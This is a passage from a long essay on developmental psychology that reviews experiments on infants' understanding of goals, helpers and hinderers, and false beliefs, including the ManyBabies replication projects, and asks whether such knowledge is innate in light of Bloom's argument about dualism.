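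Other studies found, though, that infants applied what they had learned in training only to a person who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, so the training hardly gave them a general idea of a goal. The infants in the barrier experiment had never had to reach round anything, but they still treated a needless detour as strange, so they must have known something about detours already.

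Liu (2021) suggests that three-month-olds are unsure whether reaching makes anything happen. When an adult lifts a ball, the infant cannot see how heavy it is or how hard the fingers press. A sticky mitten makes the effect obvious, because the toy moves with the hand as soon as they touch. If this is right, a clear view of cause and effect should work as well as training with the mitten. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested this with 152 untrained three-month-olds. In the main experiments, a gloved hand reached over a barrier and touched a ball, which lit up and made a soft sound. Once the barrier was gone, infants saw the hand take the same curved path or a direct one.

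| What infants saw the hand do | Infants | Looking at curved reach | Looking at direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand lifts a ball | 20 | 18.0 s | 16.8 s |
| Bare hand lifts a ball | 20 | 9.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Gloved hand touches the ball, which lights up | 20 | 15.4 s | 12.4 s |
| The same, but the barrier was never in the way | 20 | 8.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Hand stops 2 cm short and the ball lights up half a second later | 20 | 15.3 s | 16.4 s |
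| Repeat of the experiment with touch | 26 | 12.2 s | 7.8 s |
| Repeat of the experiment with the gap and delay | 26 | 11.4 s | 12.9 s |

When the hand made the ball light up by touching it, infants looked longer at the needless detour. A gap of two centimetres and half a second abolished the effect. Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a preregistered plan and researchers who did not know which version each infant was seeing, and they got the same result. This is much better evidence than the bare-hand result, which comes from one small experiment with a p-value just under the threshold (p = 0.043) and did not differ reliably from the result with the glove.

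It is less clear what the infants understood. They may expect people to act efficiently, or they may only track whatever affects the path of an action that has an effect. In that case, they would look longer at the curved reach because something has vanished from a familiar scene. The experiments do not rule this out or show that three-month-olds can tell a deliberate action from an accident, as six-month-olds can.

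The role of contact is awkward for Bloom's argument because the contact principle belongs to the object system, yet here it governs how infants respond to an agent. Liu and colleagues leave open whether babies first grasp causes in people's actions and later extend the idea to colliding objects, or grasp both at once. Two separate systems could each contain a rule about contact. But infants do not seem to think agents are exempt from physical constraints, whether or not they expect human bodies to be solid.

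### Working out what someone wants

If agents weigh what they gain against what it costs them, an observer can reason backwards from the effort to the gain. Someone who walks five miles for a particular loaf of bread must like it more than the bread she would not cross the street for. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants reason in this way. They start from a simple equation:

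U = R − C

U is the utility of an action, R is the reward of reaching the goal, and C is the cost of getting there. In the rule's simplest form, an agent acts when R is greater than C and otherwise does not.

The infants saw animations in which a circle could jump over barriers of different heights to reach either of two other characters, a triangle and a square. In made-up numbers, a low barrier might take 1 unit of effort to jump, a medium one 3 and a high one 5.

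- For the triangle, the circle jumps the medium barrier and refuses the high one. The triangle's reward is therefore more than 3 and at most 5.
- For the square, the circle jumps the low barrier and refuses the medium one. The square's reward is therefore more than 1 and at most 3.

The triangle must be worth more than the square, because its lowest possible value is higher than the square's highest. Once the barriers are gone and the circle is halfway between the two, reaching either one takes the same effort, so effort doesn't affect the choice. If the rewards are 4 and 2 and each trip takes 1 unit of effort, the reward minus the effort is 3 for the triangle and 1 for the square, so the circle should choose the triangle.

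An observer can tell that the circle values the triangle more than the square because it jumps the medium barrier for the triangle and refuses to jump it for the square. Someone who saw only the jumps would know that the triangle is worth more than 3 and the square more than 1, but the square could still be worth more. Seeing only the refusals would not settle the question either.

The researchers' own model is less rigid. It allows that agents sometimes make poor choices, so that a refusal makes a high reward unlikely without excluding it. The observer combines what she sees with her prior expectations by Bayes' theorem:

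P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) × P(R, C)

In words, the probability of a combination of rewards and costs, given the actions A, is proportional to how likely those actions would be under that combination, multiplied by how likely the combination was to begin with.

Eighty ten-month-olds took part in three experiments. In the first, which used barriers, infants looked at the circle for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the target for which it had made less effort, and for 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. The jumps lasted equally long, and the circle approached and refused each target equally often, so infants could not have relied on counting its choices. Because they might still have gone by the length or speed of the jump, a second experiment used ramps of different steepness (30.9 seconds against 27.1), and a third used trenches of different widths, after showing infants a ball that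 fell into each trench and shattered (23.1 against 17.5). Overall, the difference was a little over five seconds.

The researchers did not predict the direction of the difference in the first experiment, but they did in the next two, and they preregistered the third. They also compared their model with simpler ones that tracked only costs, only rewards, or particular cues such as distance. Only the full model accounted for both these results and several older findings.

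Liu and colleagues do not know what infants take "cost" to be. It could be the effort an agent feels, or the physical work of moving a body over a distance. If it is physical work, infants are using their knowledge of objects to understand agents, and the agent system is less independent of the object system than Bloom's picture suggests. Infants may also count costs that involve no force. *Dangerous Ground* presents evidence that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' actions, even when the agents are never harmed.

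### Goals without minds

An infant could do much of this without any idea that agents have minds. In *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Gergely Csibra and György Gergely distinguish saying that a chicken crossed the road "to get to the other side", which refers only to an outcome, from saying that it *wanted* to be on the other side, which refers to its mental state. They think that infants use the first kind of explanation, which they call teleological. An infant who knows the end point and the layout, and who assumes that agents are efficient, can predict the path an agent will take. On their account, children construct explanations in terms of desires later, by extending the teleological kind.

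The experiments on effort are some evidence against this view. Infants can't see the triangle's value and can infer it only from what the circle will do to reach it, and a hidden quantity that drives one agent's choices looks a lot like a desire. But only one agent made choices, so infants may have concluded that the triangle was the better thing for anyone to reach. The experiments did not include a second agent with the opposite preferences, which would help to separate the two readings.

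The difference matters for Bloom because dualism is a view about minds. An infant who expects agents to take short cuts to their goals thinks about agents differently from how she thinks about objects. But that expectation alone does not give her the idea that agents have an inner life, let alone one that could exist without a body. Representing what others believe is a further step again.

### People as company

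Infants also deal with people in ways that have little to do with goals. They look back at someone who looks at them, follow shifts in that person's attention, and tend to copy emotional expressions and mouth movements, such as sticking out the tongue. Efficiency plays no part in these exchanges, so Spelke assigns them to the social system.

Spelke admits that the behaviour of very young babies is hard to study. Newborns reliably copy only a few mouth movements, sometimes after long delays, and they stop after a few months. Much of the evidence therefore comes from infants who watch others interact. Four-month-olds looked longer at a character who had imitated someone than at one who had responded with a different action. In another experiment, infants watched several large characters comfort small ones that cried like babies. The infants then expected two large characters who had comforted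 the same "baby" to approach each other, although the two had never met.

Ashley Thomas and her colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a video of their own parent imitating one of two puppets. Later the parent was gone, both puppets moved their mouths, and a voice called the infant by name. Infants looked towards the puppet their parent had imitated, as if it were the one likely to know them. They showed no preference when a stranger had imitated the puppet.

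Jenkin and Markson accept that there is a social system but doubt that it is core in the same sense as the other systems. *Learning in the Social Being System* points out that newborns distinguish faces of every race equally well, but at around six months infants begin to do worse with faces of races they rarely see. Exposure to such faces can prevent the change. If experience reshapes the social system in this way, the system lacks the constancy that core knowledge is supposed to have. Spelke replies that experience changes the perception of faces, which feeds the social system, but not the system itself. She calls this a largely untested prediction, and it will be hard to test as long as researchers can study infants' perception and core knowledge only by measuring where infants look.

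### Why an infant might not see both at once

Spelke thinks infants have two systems for understanding people, rather than a simpler single one, because young infants seem unable to combine goals with social engagement. At nine months, infants smile at people who imitate their aimless gestures, but not at people who imitate what they do with objects. Before about ten months, they accept a toy from anyone and show no understanding of gifts. If two people who are talking swap sides, ten-month-olds expect them to turn to face each other again. Younger infants are no more surprised when one turns away from the other than when they face each other.

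*Thematic roles*, a review, provides independent support. It describes infants who watched one puppet give another a flower. When the giver became the receiver, infants of ten and a half and twelve months noticed, but nine-month-olds did not. Giving is a good test because it involves both an object and a relationship between people.

Spelke explains the failures by competition for attention, drawing an analogy with the object and number systems. When adults look at one, two or three dots, they attend to each dot, and their brains do not show the response to number that they show for large sets. When Daniel Hyde and Justin Wood prevented people from attending to the dots one by one, the response appeared for small sets too. People can attend to the individual objects or to the set, but not to both at once. Spelke suspects that the systems compete because each runs a simulation, which takes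 up attention. If the agent and social systems are similar, an infant who is simulating what a woman wants with a cup has no attention left for what she is sharing with her friend.

The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has shown the same trade-off for people as directly as Hyde and Wood showed it for dots. A nine-month-old might also fail to understand a gift because gifts are complicated.

If Spelke is right, infants must combine two ways of thinking about people before they can think about a person in the way Bloom's argument requires.

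### What language might add

Between about nine and fourteen months, infants start to understand offers of objects, to point, to follow other people's pointing, and to look back and forth between a toy and a companion. Spelke suspects that language is partly responsible for these changes. When a parent says "Look, a duck", the word "look" is an invitation to share something, which falls within the social system, and "duck" names an object, which falls within the object system. A baby who can follow the phrase encounters a single act that is both social and about an object.

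Infants do use such phrases. The ten-month-olds who failed to infer two objects from a duck and a shoe had heard no names. In a version with speech, nine-month-olds inferred two objects when an adult named a truck and then a duck, but not when the adult called both "a toy" or just said "look at this".

In Spelke's account, the change has two stages. At about ten months, infants begin to see people as *social agents*, whose actions can have a goal and a social purpose at once. At about twelve months, they begin to see that people can experience the same thing in different ways. A pet can be "an animal", "a dog" or "Fido", and a speaker who chooses one of these words conveys a particular view of it. She argues that words can do this because they are much more compact than simulations, which lets the mind hold material from two systems together and combine it.

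Susan Goldin-Meadow, who studies deaf children with hearing parents, offers a way to test part of this. Some of these children have no access to a sign language and invent their own system of gestures, known as homesign. Spelke accepts that if these children come to understand gift-giving along with their invented language, then having a language is what matters, even if it isn't an established one. She still predicts that they will be slower to learn from their culture, because an established language carries the concepts that generations of speakers have found useful.

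Spelke says the question is open. So far the case for language rests heavily on timing, and much else changes in a baby's life between nine and fourteen months. Infants who understand pointing earlier may also find words easier to learn.

### Helpers and hinderers

Bloom helped to start a line of research that seems to contradict Spelke's timetable. In a short animation that he, Valerie Kuhlmeier and Karen Wynn used in a 2003 study, a ball tries to climb a steep hill and fails. A triangle or a square then pushes it to the top or to the bottom. Researchers have since used this method with several measures, and *Variability in social reasoning* reports that infants in those studies showed broadly consistent expectations about helpers and hinderers. If an infant understands that the triangle is *helping*, she understands a goal and a social relationship together.

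In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a climber puppet that one character pushed up a hill and another pushed down. When offered both characters, infants of both ages tended to reach for the helper. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people begin to judge others' conduct before they can talk.

The climber bounced when it reached the top, and critics soon suggested that infants might simply like whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations by varying whether the climber bounced and whether it looked towards its goal. She reports that infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber's gaze. This makes sense if infants needed to see that the climber wanted to get up the hill.

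Replications have gone badly. In a related study from 2011, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that had helped another puppet open a box to get a toy. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat this result, each with a different group of experimenters. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

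ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories formed in 2015 to repeat important findings on a large scale, then studied the question in its fourth project. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that the project tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Some infants saw the usual scenes with a climber. Others saw characters push an inanimate object up or down the hill, to test whether infants just like upward pushes. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper. Of those who saw the object, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

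With hundreds of infants, a preference close to the original size would have been obvious. The researchers conclude that the effect in the hill experiment is weaker than psychologists had thought, appears later, or does not exist. They had to exclude almost half of the infants they tested, which shows how hard it is to get a clear choice from a baby. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of a decade of ManyBabies projects, similarly says that larger samples alone do not overcome the limits of current methods. Noisy measurement could hide a small preference, but it would take a great deal of noise to make a preference shared by three-quarters of infants look like an even split.

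Other evidence supports the effect more strongly. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene where the protagonist has lost its ball. The experimenters suggest that they found this preference because the scene produces a larger effect than the hill or the box, and because looking is a more sensitive measure than a single reach. These infants were also older than any in the ManyBabies analysis, and past the age at which Spelke expects infants to begin to understand social actions. However, a preference that emerges late cannot fully explain the mixed results, because Schlingloff's infants were older still.

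Spelke had doubts about the interpretation before the large replication came out. She says that looking and touching are ways of exploring, and that people also look and touch at bars and parties when they want to get to know someone. The helper ends a string of failures and lets the climber do something new, so an infant may reach for it out of curiosity. In her later reply to critics, she adds that infants may regard the helper as a more effective *agent*, or may like it without understanding that it helped. She also argues that core knowledge is the wrong place to look for moral judgement. A character who pushes a climber uphill may be kind or may just want it out of the way. The push looks the same in both cases, so a system that works from what the infant sees cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

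Hamlin disagrees with the whole timetable. In *Core morality?* (2023), she reviews evidence that young infants have a robust understanding of social goals and intentions, which she takes to fit an early "moral core". Her result with the climber's gaze fits her view, since infants' choices seem to depend on what the climber is trying to do, but it would be stronger evidence if infants reliably preferred the helper. The failed replications are also a problem for the curiosity explanation, since infants who find the helper more interesting should still reach for it more often.

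The dispute bears on Bloom's own theory as well as on the original experiments, in which he took part. If Hamlin is right, infants treat a person's aims and her relations with others as parts of one subject from early on, which is close to the single system for souls that Bloom described. On Spelke's account, infants have no such system in their first nine months. The ManyBabies result does not settle the dispute, but it removes much of the evidence that infants that young connect a person's aims with her relations with others.

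## Do infants understand what other people believe?

People act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. An infant who knows only that a woman wants her tea will expect her to go to wherever the tea is. If someone has moved the cup without her seeing, the woman will go to the wrong place, and an observer can foresee this only by keeping track of what she has missed. Psychologists test children's understanding of beliefs using situations in which someone is mistaken, because when a belief is true, a child can predict what the person will do from the facts alone.

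### The moved chocolate

The classic test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home.

Adults say he will look in the first cupboard. Four-year-olds usually answer questions about such stories correctly and can explain their answers, but most three-year-olds say the character will look where the object really is. Many psychologists, including Perner, concluded that children's understanding changes at about four, when they begin to see that a belief represents the world and may represent it wrongly.

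Others blame the test, which requires a child to follow a story, remember where everything was, interpret the question and hold back the answer she knows to be true. In 2000 Bloom and Tim German made this case, arguing that psychologists should abandon the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. Some evidence from easier versions supports them. When an experimenter just says "I wonder where she will look" and watches the child's eyes, three-year-olds and even some two-year-olds tend to look where the character wrongly believes the object is.

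### A toy that moves behind someone's back

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested even younger children with a task that used no words. The infants watched a woman play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box opposite a yellow one. She reached into the green box twice more. Each infant then saw one of four events, in which the toy or a box moved by itself. Finally, the woman reached into one of the boxes and stopped with her hand inside, and the experimenters timed how long the infant looked.

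| What happens before the final reach | Where the toy is | Where she should think it is | Reach that infants watched longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches the yellow box move and return | Green | Green | Yellow |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| The toy moves to the yellow box while she cannot see | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
| She watches the toy move to the yellow box, then it returns while she cannot see | Green | Yellow | Green |

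In all four cases infants looked longer when the woman reached into the box where she had no reason to expect the toy. The difference was also clear in the two false-belief cases alone (p < 0.0004). The event in the last row is especially useful because the woman had only ever reached into the green box and the toy was back there, so an infant who went by her habits or the toy's actual location would have expected her to reach there again.

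The experiment was small, with 56 infants in eight groups of seven. The evidence on false beliefs comes from four of those groups, a total of 28 infants, each of whom saw one test event.

Infants might also have used a rule of thumb, that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon considered this but preferred their own reading for two reasons. The first was their assumption that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour, which is the point in dispute. The second was better. In other experiments, which they had presented only at conferences, infants predicted where a woman would search even when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to work out its location from clues.

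Ted Ruffman and Perner list further possible explanations in their reply to Leslie, a psychologist who had welcomed the result. Infants' brains may record combinations of a person, an object and a place, and infants may look longer at a new combination. Or infants may explain actions by goals and circumstances, in the teleological way that Csibra and Gergely describe. The last explanation is the least convincing here, because an infant who reasoned from the woman's goal and the toy's actual position would expect her to go to the box that contains the toy.

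A later experiment makes the result look less like an understanding of beliefs. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, ran a similar test with 16-month-olds but brought in a new person at the end. The infants expected the newcomer to act on the belief of the person who had left. Beliefs belong to individuals, and nine-month-olds already treat goals and preferences that way. If 16-month-olds attribute one woman's belief to another, they may be tracking where people in general will look rather than what a particular woman thinks. The rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it does not explain the result either, since the newcomer had seen nothing.

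Other researchers have reported signs that infants are sensitive to beliefs in their first year. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, found that seven-month-olds looked longer at a character who was mistaken about a ball than at one who was not, though six-month-olds did not. This suggests that the older babies noticed something different about the mistaken character, but it does not show that they expected the character to act on the mistake.

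### Looking ahead, and the failed replications

Looking time measures a child's response after an event. An eye-tracker can also record where she looks *before* anything happens, which seems a more direct measure of what she expects. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2 year olds*, used this method with 20 children aged 25 months. In their videos, a woman watches from behind a panel as a puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes. Above each box is a window through which she can reach. She turns away, the puppet removes the ball from the scene, and she turns back. A light and a chime then signal that she is about to reach. The children tended to look at the window above the box where she should have thought the ball was. They could not have been looking there because of the ball's real location, since it was no longer in either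 box.

This became one of the main findings in favour of early belief understanding, but later studies have failed to replicate it. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find the effect in 48 two- and three-year-olds, or in a preregistered experiment with 78 children of the original age. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, also failed to find it when they tested 160 children with the original videos. Southgate and Csibra were on that team, so the failure is hard to blame on hostile or careless experimenters.

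Only about half of the 160 children looked ahead to the correct window even when the woman knew where the ball was. The children who did so then failed to look ahead correctly when she was mistaken. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable for testing false-belief understanding at this age. Their result removes support for early belief understanding, but it is weak evidence against it, because we can't learn what a child thinks about a mistaken reach if she doesn't anticipate even an ordinary one.

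The problem extends beyond one set of videos. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected 65 replication studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes whatever the method. This tally does not pool effect sizes, but it includes unpublished studies.

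Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?*, looked for a pattern in which tasks replicate. One suggestion in this literature is that the more reliable tasks are those a child can solve by distinguishing someone who knows something from someone who doesn't. In several replications that fit this idea, participants looked in advance at the correct place when a character had a true belief, but looked at both places about equally when the belief was false. They could have done this without understanding false belief.

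### What ManyBabies 2 tested

The second project of the ManyBabies consortium studied this distinction between knowledge and ignorance. Its team included researchers who had reported early belief understanding, including Baillargeon, and others who had failed to replicate those findings. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, none of whom saw a character with a false belief.

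In the project's animations, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into an opaque tunnel that forks into two exits, comes out of one and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows it into the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds. A viewer who understands the chase should look at the exit nearest the mouse. The new animations solved the earlier problem, since in pilot studies nearly 70 per cent of first looks went to the correct exit, for both toddlers and adults.

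In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either saw the mouse move, or saw it enter the tunnel and then left until the mouse was hidden. A bear that saw where the mouse went should come out on the correct side. Viewers should be less sure about a bear that did not see this, or might even expect it to come out on the wrong side.

Adults behaved as predicted. Of the time they spent looking at the two exits, they spent about 58 per cent on the one beside the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, with about 56 per cent when the bear knew and 66 per cent when it did not. (These percentages come from the statistical model in Zimmer's dissertation, which includes the full manuscript.) The toddlers' looking times were about 21 times more likely if the bear's knowledge affected where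 they looked than if it did not.

Nobody has a good explanation for this result. Toddlers may have looked at wherever the mouse was and ignored what the bear could see. They did keep their eyes on the mouse while it changed boxes, whereas adults kept glancing back at the bear. Tracking the mouse would account for where toddlers looked in each condition, but not for the difference between conditions. The team also considers whether toddlers reasoned more than the task required, expecting the mouse to help the ignorant bear by giving away its own hiding place. Neither a toddler's age nor how well their gaze had anticipated the action in earlier trials made a detectable difference.

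Before collecting data, the team warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret. They had designed the events to match a planned comparison of true and false beliefs, which they have not yet run, and this made the sequence longer and busier than a test of knowledge against ignorance needs to be. In some everyday situations, children do take account of what others have seen. In an older study, children nearing three pointed to a hidden toy more often if their parent had been out of the room when someone hid it. Still, an improved version of the method, used with hundreds of toddlers, failed to detect them distinguishing knowledge from ignorance, which most theories expect children to do before they understand false beliefs. This does not show that toddlers can't recognise ignorance, but it leaves even less reason to trust the earlier reports of false-belief understanding that came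 from the same method.

### Three accounts of how children come to understand beliefs

Leslie (2005) defends an innate mechanism specialized for theory of mind, which he thinks matures during the second year. His main argument is that mental states are invisible, so a child must somehow be ready to notice them before she can learn anything about them. He adds that 18-month-olds understand pretending. A child who understands that her mother is treating a banana as a telephone can already grasp that someone may represent a thing differently from how it really is.

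According to Leslie, three-year-olds fail because the mechanism first attributes to other people whatever the child herself believes, since people are usually right about everyday matters. To pass the chocolate task, she has to suppress that answer. He compares this with the way two-year-olds search for a ball as if it could pass through a barrier, although infants look longer when a ball seems to do so. In one unpublished experiment, two-year-olds searched in the wrong place with their hands but looked at the right one when the experimenter wondered aloud where the ball was. If children can know that objects are solid and still search in the wrong place, they could also know about beliefs and still fail the chocolate task.

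The comparison is attractive, but it depends on how secure the evidence for the early successes is. Findings about infants' expectations of hidden objects have held up much better than the finding of anticipatory looking at 25 months. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) nevertheless take a position similar to Leslie's. They describe infants as relying on a principle of consistency, which holds that agents act in keeping with their mental states, and they apply it to goals, knowledge and ignorance, and false beliefs.

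In 2009, the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed a second account, in which people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One appears early and works quickly, but it tracks only simple relations between a person, an object and a place, which often give the same predictions as beliefs. The other develops later, with language and general reasoning, and is flexible but slow and effortful. The proposal explains why infants might pass a test about a moved toy while three-year-olds fail a question about one. Researchers can test the account because it predicts that the early system should fail whenever success depends on *how* someone sees a thing, not just whether she has seen it.

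Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) also describe two steps, but they divide them differently. They think that infants and toddlers first understand beliefs in a practical way, when they respond directly to someone who is acting on a mistake. In their view, children cannot stand back, compare two perspectives and judge what a third person will do before they reach preschool age. If so, experiments in which a child only watches strangers on a screen are poorly suited to detecting the early ability.

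Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist, holds that people learn mindreading from others, much as they learn to read print. She attributes many of the infant results to general processes such as attention and memory. Perner, too, thinks that children construct their understanding of beliefs. He and Ruffman suggest that infants may inherit some rules about behaviour from ancestors they share with other primates, or pick them up by noticing regularities, and that language later transforms these rules. Leslie appeals to brain regions that specialize in theory of mind, but Perner and Ruffman reply that specialization does not show that anything is innate. They point out that a region once thought to serve only face perception turned out to specialize in cars in car enthusiasts.

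Deaf people in Nicaragua provide some support for this third account. The first creators of Nicaraguan Sign Language grew up without an established language, and even as adults they had difficulty attributing false beliefs to others. Hearing toddlers seem to learn something about the words for mental states quite early. In another of Zimmer's studies, 199 children aged 27 months already distinguished "know" from "think", judging by where they looked, though children cannot usually explain the difference until they are four or five.

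The failed replications most weaken the case for an innate mechanism, because that account predicts early competence. They also weaken the two-system account, which researchers developed partly to explain why infants succeed where older children fail. If infants do not succeed, there is less need for a separate early system. The constructivists have the least to explain, but they still need a convincing account of the looking times at 15 months. They would have to specify which rule infants use, and the experiment with the newcomer casts doubt on the most obvious candidate.

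### Spelke's limit: seeing and seeing as

Spelke's position does not fit neatly into any of these groups. She has found evidence of early sensitivity herself. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), she and Woo report three experiments with 118 children aged 15 months. The toddlers evaluated characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location prevented a well-meant act from helping. If the result holds, toddlers combine a character's goal with what that character has or hasn't seen. However, the experiments measured social evaluation, an area where other findings have proved fragile.

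Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, tested the limits of this ability. The pictures they used looked different from different sides, such as a face that is upright for one viewer and upside down for another, or a drawing that looks like a rabbit one way up and a duck the other. Toddlers watched a man reach for one of two pictures, which he saw from a different angle than they did. The man or the toddler then moved so that both had the same view, and the man reached for each picture in turn.

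A toddler who understood that the man had been reaching for what looked to *him* like a duck should expect him to reach for the duck again. Toddlers did not interpret his goal by how the pictures looked to him in any of these experiments, and they did not consistently interpret it by how the pictures had looked to themselves either. They did succeed in a similar experiment, with 32 toddlers, that tested whether they understood if the man could see a picture at all.

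Psychologists have long distinguished understanding *what* someone sees from understanding *how* it looks to them, and usually date the second ability to about age four. The toddlers' failure fits that timetable, and Apperly and Butterfill's early system should produce this kind of failure. It is harder to reconcile with Spelke's proposal that, at around their first birthday, children begin to grasp that two people can experience the same thing differently. She could reply that children first grasp this in conversation, and that a man silently reaching for a picture gives them no words to interpret. Researchers could easily test this by having the man name what he sees.

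### Which ability does Bloom need?

If Bloom needs to claim only that babies see people as more than objects, evidence that they understand other people's goals may be enough, and the failed false-belief experiments do not weaken his case.

But infants' understanding of goals gives them little reason to think of a mind as separable from a body. In the barrier experiments, infants expected an object to take the shortest path round another. Something without a body would have no path to take and no effort to save, so infants would have nothing to predict. Imagining that a person could leave her body behind seems to require thinking about her mental life in its own right, as thoughts and memories that are hers and need not match what is happening around her. False belief is a simple case of this, as when Maxi thinks his chocolate is in one cupboard but it is in the other.

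A child who understands that people can have false beliefs need not be a dualist. She can know that Maxi is mistaken and assume that the mistake is in his head, just as she assumes that his hunger is in his stomach. Understanding beliefs may be necessary for thinking that a mind could exist without a body, but it is not sufficient.

Bloom's choice of premise also affects when dualist intuitions should appear. If understanding goals is enough, they could begin in the first year and be much the same everywhere. If they require an understanding of beliefs, they should appear later, and if Perner or Heyes is right, they should depend on the language and people a child grows up with. There is much better evidence that infants understand goals than that they understand beliefs, but starting from goals leaves Bloom with more to explain about how people come to imagine a mind that could survive without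 its body.

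## Is this knowledge innate?

The youngest infants tested were two and a half months old in the experiments on hidden objects and three months old in those on reaching. By then babies have spent hundreds of hours looking at the world and could have learned some of what they know. Bloom calls people natural-born dualists, which suggests that the systems for thinking about bodies and agents are both there from the start. His argument doesn't require this, because dualism could still be a by-product if every baby quickly learned to think about bodies in one way and agents in another. But the more babies have to learn, the more their intuitions could depend on their surroundings, and the less reason there is to expect the same intuitions everywhere.

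### What "innate" means

People who call an ability innate may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What "innate" might mean | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present at birth | Newborns have the ability | Newborns see a partly hidden rod as whole, under one special condition |
| Not learned | Animals have it without the relevant experience | Chicks search for a hidden object although they have never seen anything hide |
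| Specific to one domain | It works for one kind of thing and fails for others | Adults track solid items easily but not things that pour |
| Evolved | Distantly related species share the ability and its limits | Toddlers, rats and fish recover their bearings from the shape of an enclosure |

An ability can be present at birth and still be learned. Newborns respond differently to speech in different languages because they have heard speech in the womb. An ability can also appear late without being learned, as Eleanor Gibson found with her "visual cliff", a platform with a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, both covered with glass so that every step was safe. Rats reared in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats reared in the dark walked onto both sides at first but began to avoid the deep side as their sight improved, although nothing bad had happened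 to them there. Being specific to one domain does not make an ability innate either, since reading is specialized and everyone has to learn it. A general ability to learn is not specific to any domain, but it presumably evolved.

Spelke improved on the definition in her book after a commentator objected to it. She now calls a system innate if it is present and working when an infant first gets usable information about the things the system deals with, and learned if encounters with those things shape it. This is close to the second meaning in the table, and it makes the date of birth less important than what the infant has experienced.

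Early appearance still matters because of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. As Cain explains it in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, knowledge must be innate if children have it before they could plausibly have had the experience needed to learn it. The argument is only as good as our estimate of how much experience children need.

### What newborns notice

In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and her colleagues tested newborns with a partly hidden rod, much as Kellman and Spelke had tested four-month-olds. According to Spelke, the newborns saw the rod as complete only when it moved stroboscopically, jumping rapidly from one position to the next instead of sliding. She takes this as a sign of processing in the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex. So the ability is present at birth, but in a restricted form. The experiment tested only whether newborns join up the visible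 ends of an object, not whether they expect objects to be solid or to go on existing out of sight.

Newborns also have a rough sense of number. They looked longer at a picture when the number of things in it roughly matched the number of syllables they were hearing. They distinguished 4 from 12, but not 4 from 8. Since they had to match something seen to something heard, a preference for one picture can't easily explain the result.

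The evidence on agents comes from films in which only a few points of light on an animal's body are visible. Adults recognize a walking person or hen at once when the lights move. Francesca Simion and her colleagues showed such films to newborns in 2008. *Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* reports that two-day-olds preferred the lights of a walking hen to lights that moved as a rigid object, and to the same hen upside down. They showed no preference between the hen and a version with its lights scrambled, so they must have responded to something about how the lights moved and not to the arrangement of a body. Newborns also attend equally to a walking human and a walking hen.

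Another experiment makes these results harder to interpret. When people move, they slow down on tight curves in a regular way. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) showed four-day-olds one dot that followed this rule beside another that broke it, and the newborns looked longer at the one that broke it. Méary and colleagues suggest that its motion violated the newborns' expectations. But Simion's newborns looked longer at the natural motion, and researchers called that a preference. If longer looking in either direction counts as evidence that babies are attuned to living things, we can conclude at most that newborns can tell the two kinds of motion apart.

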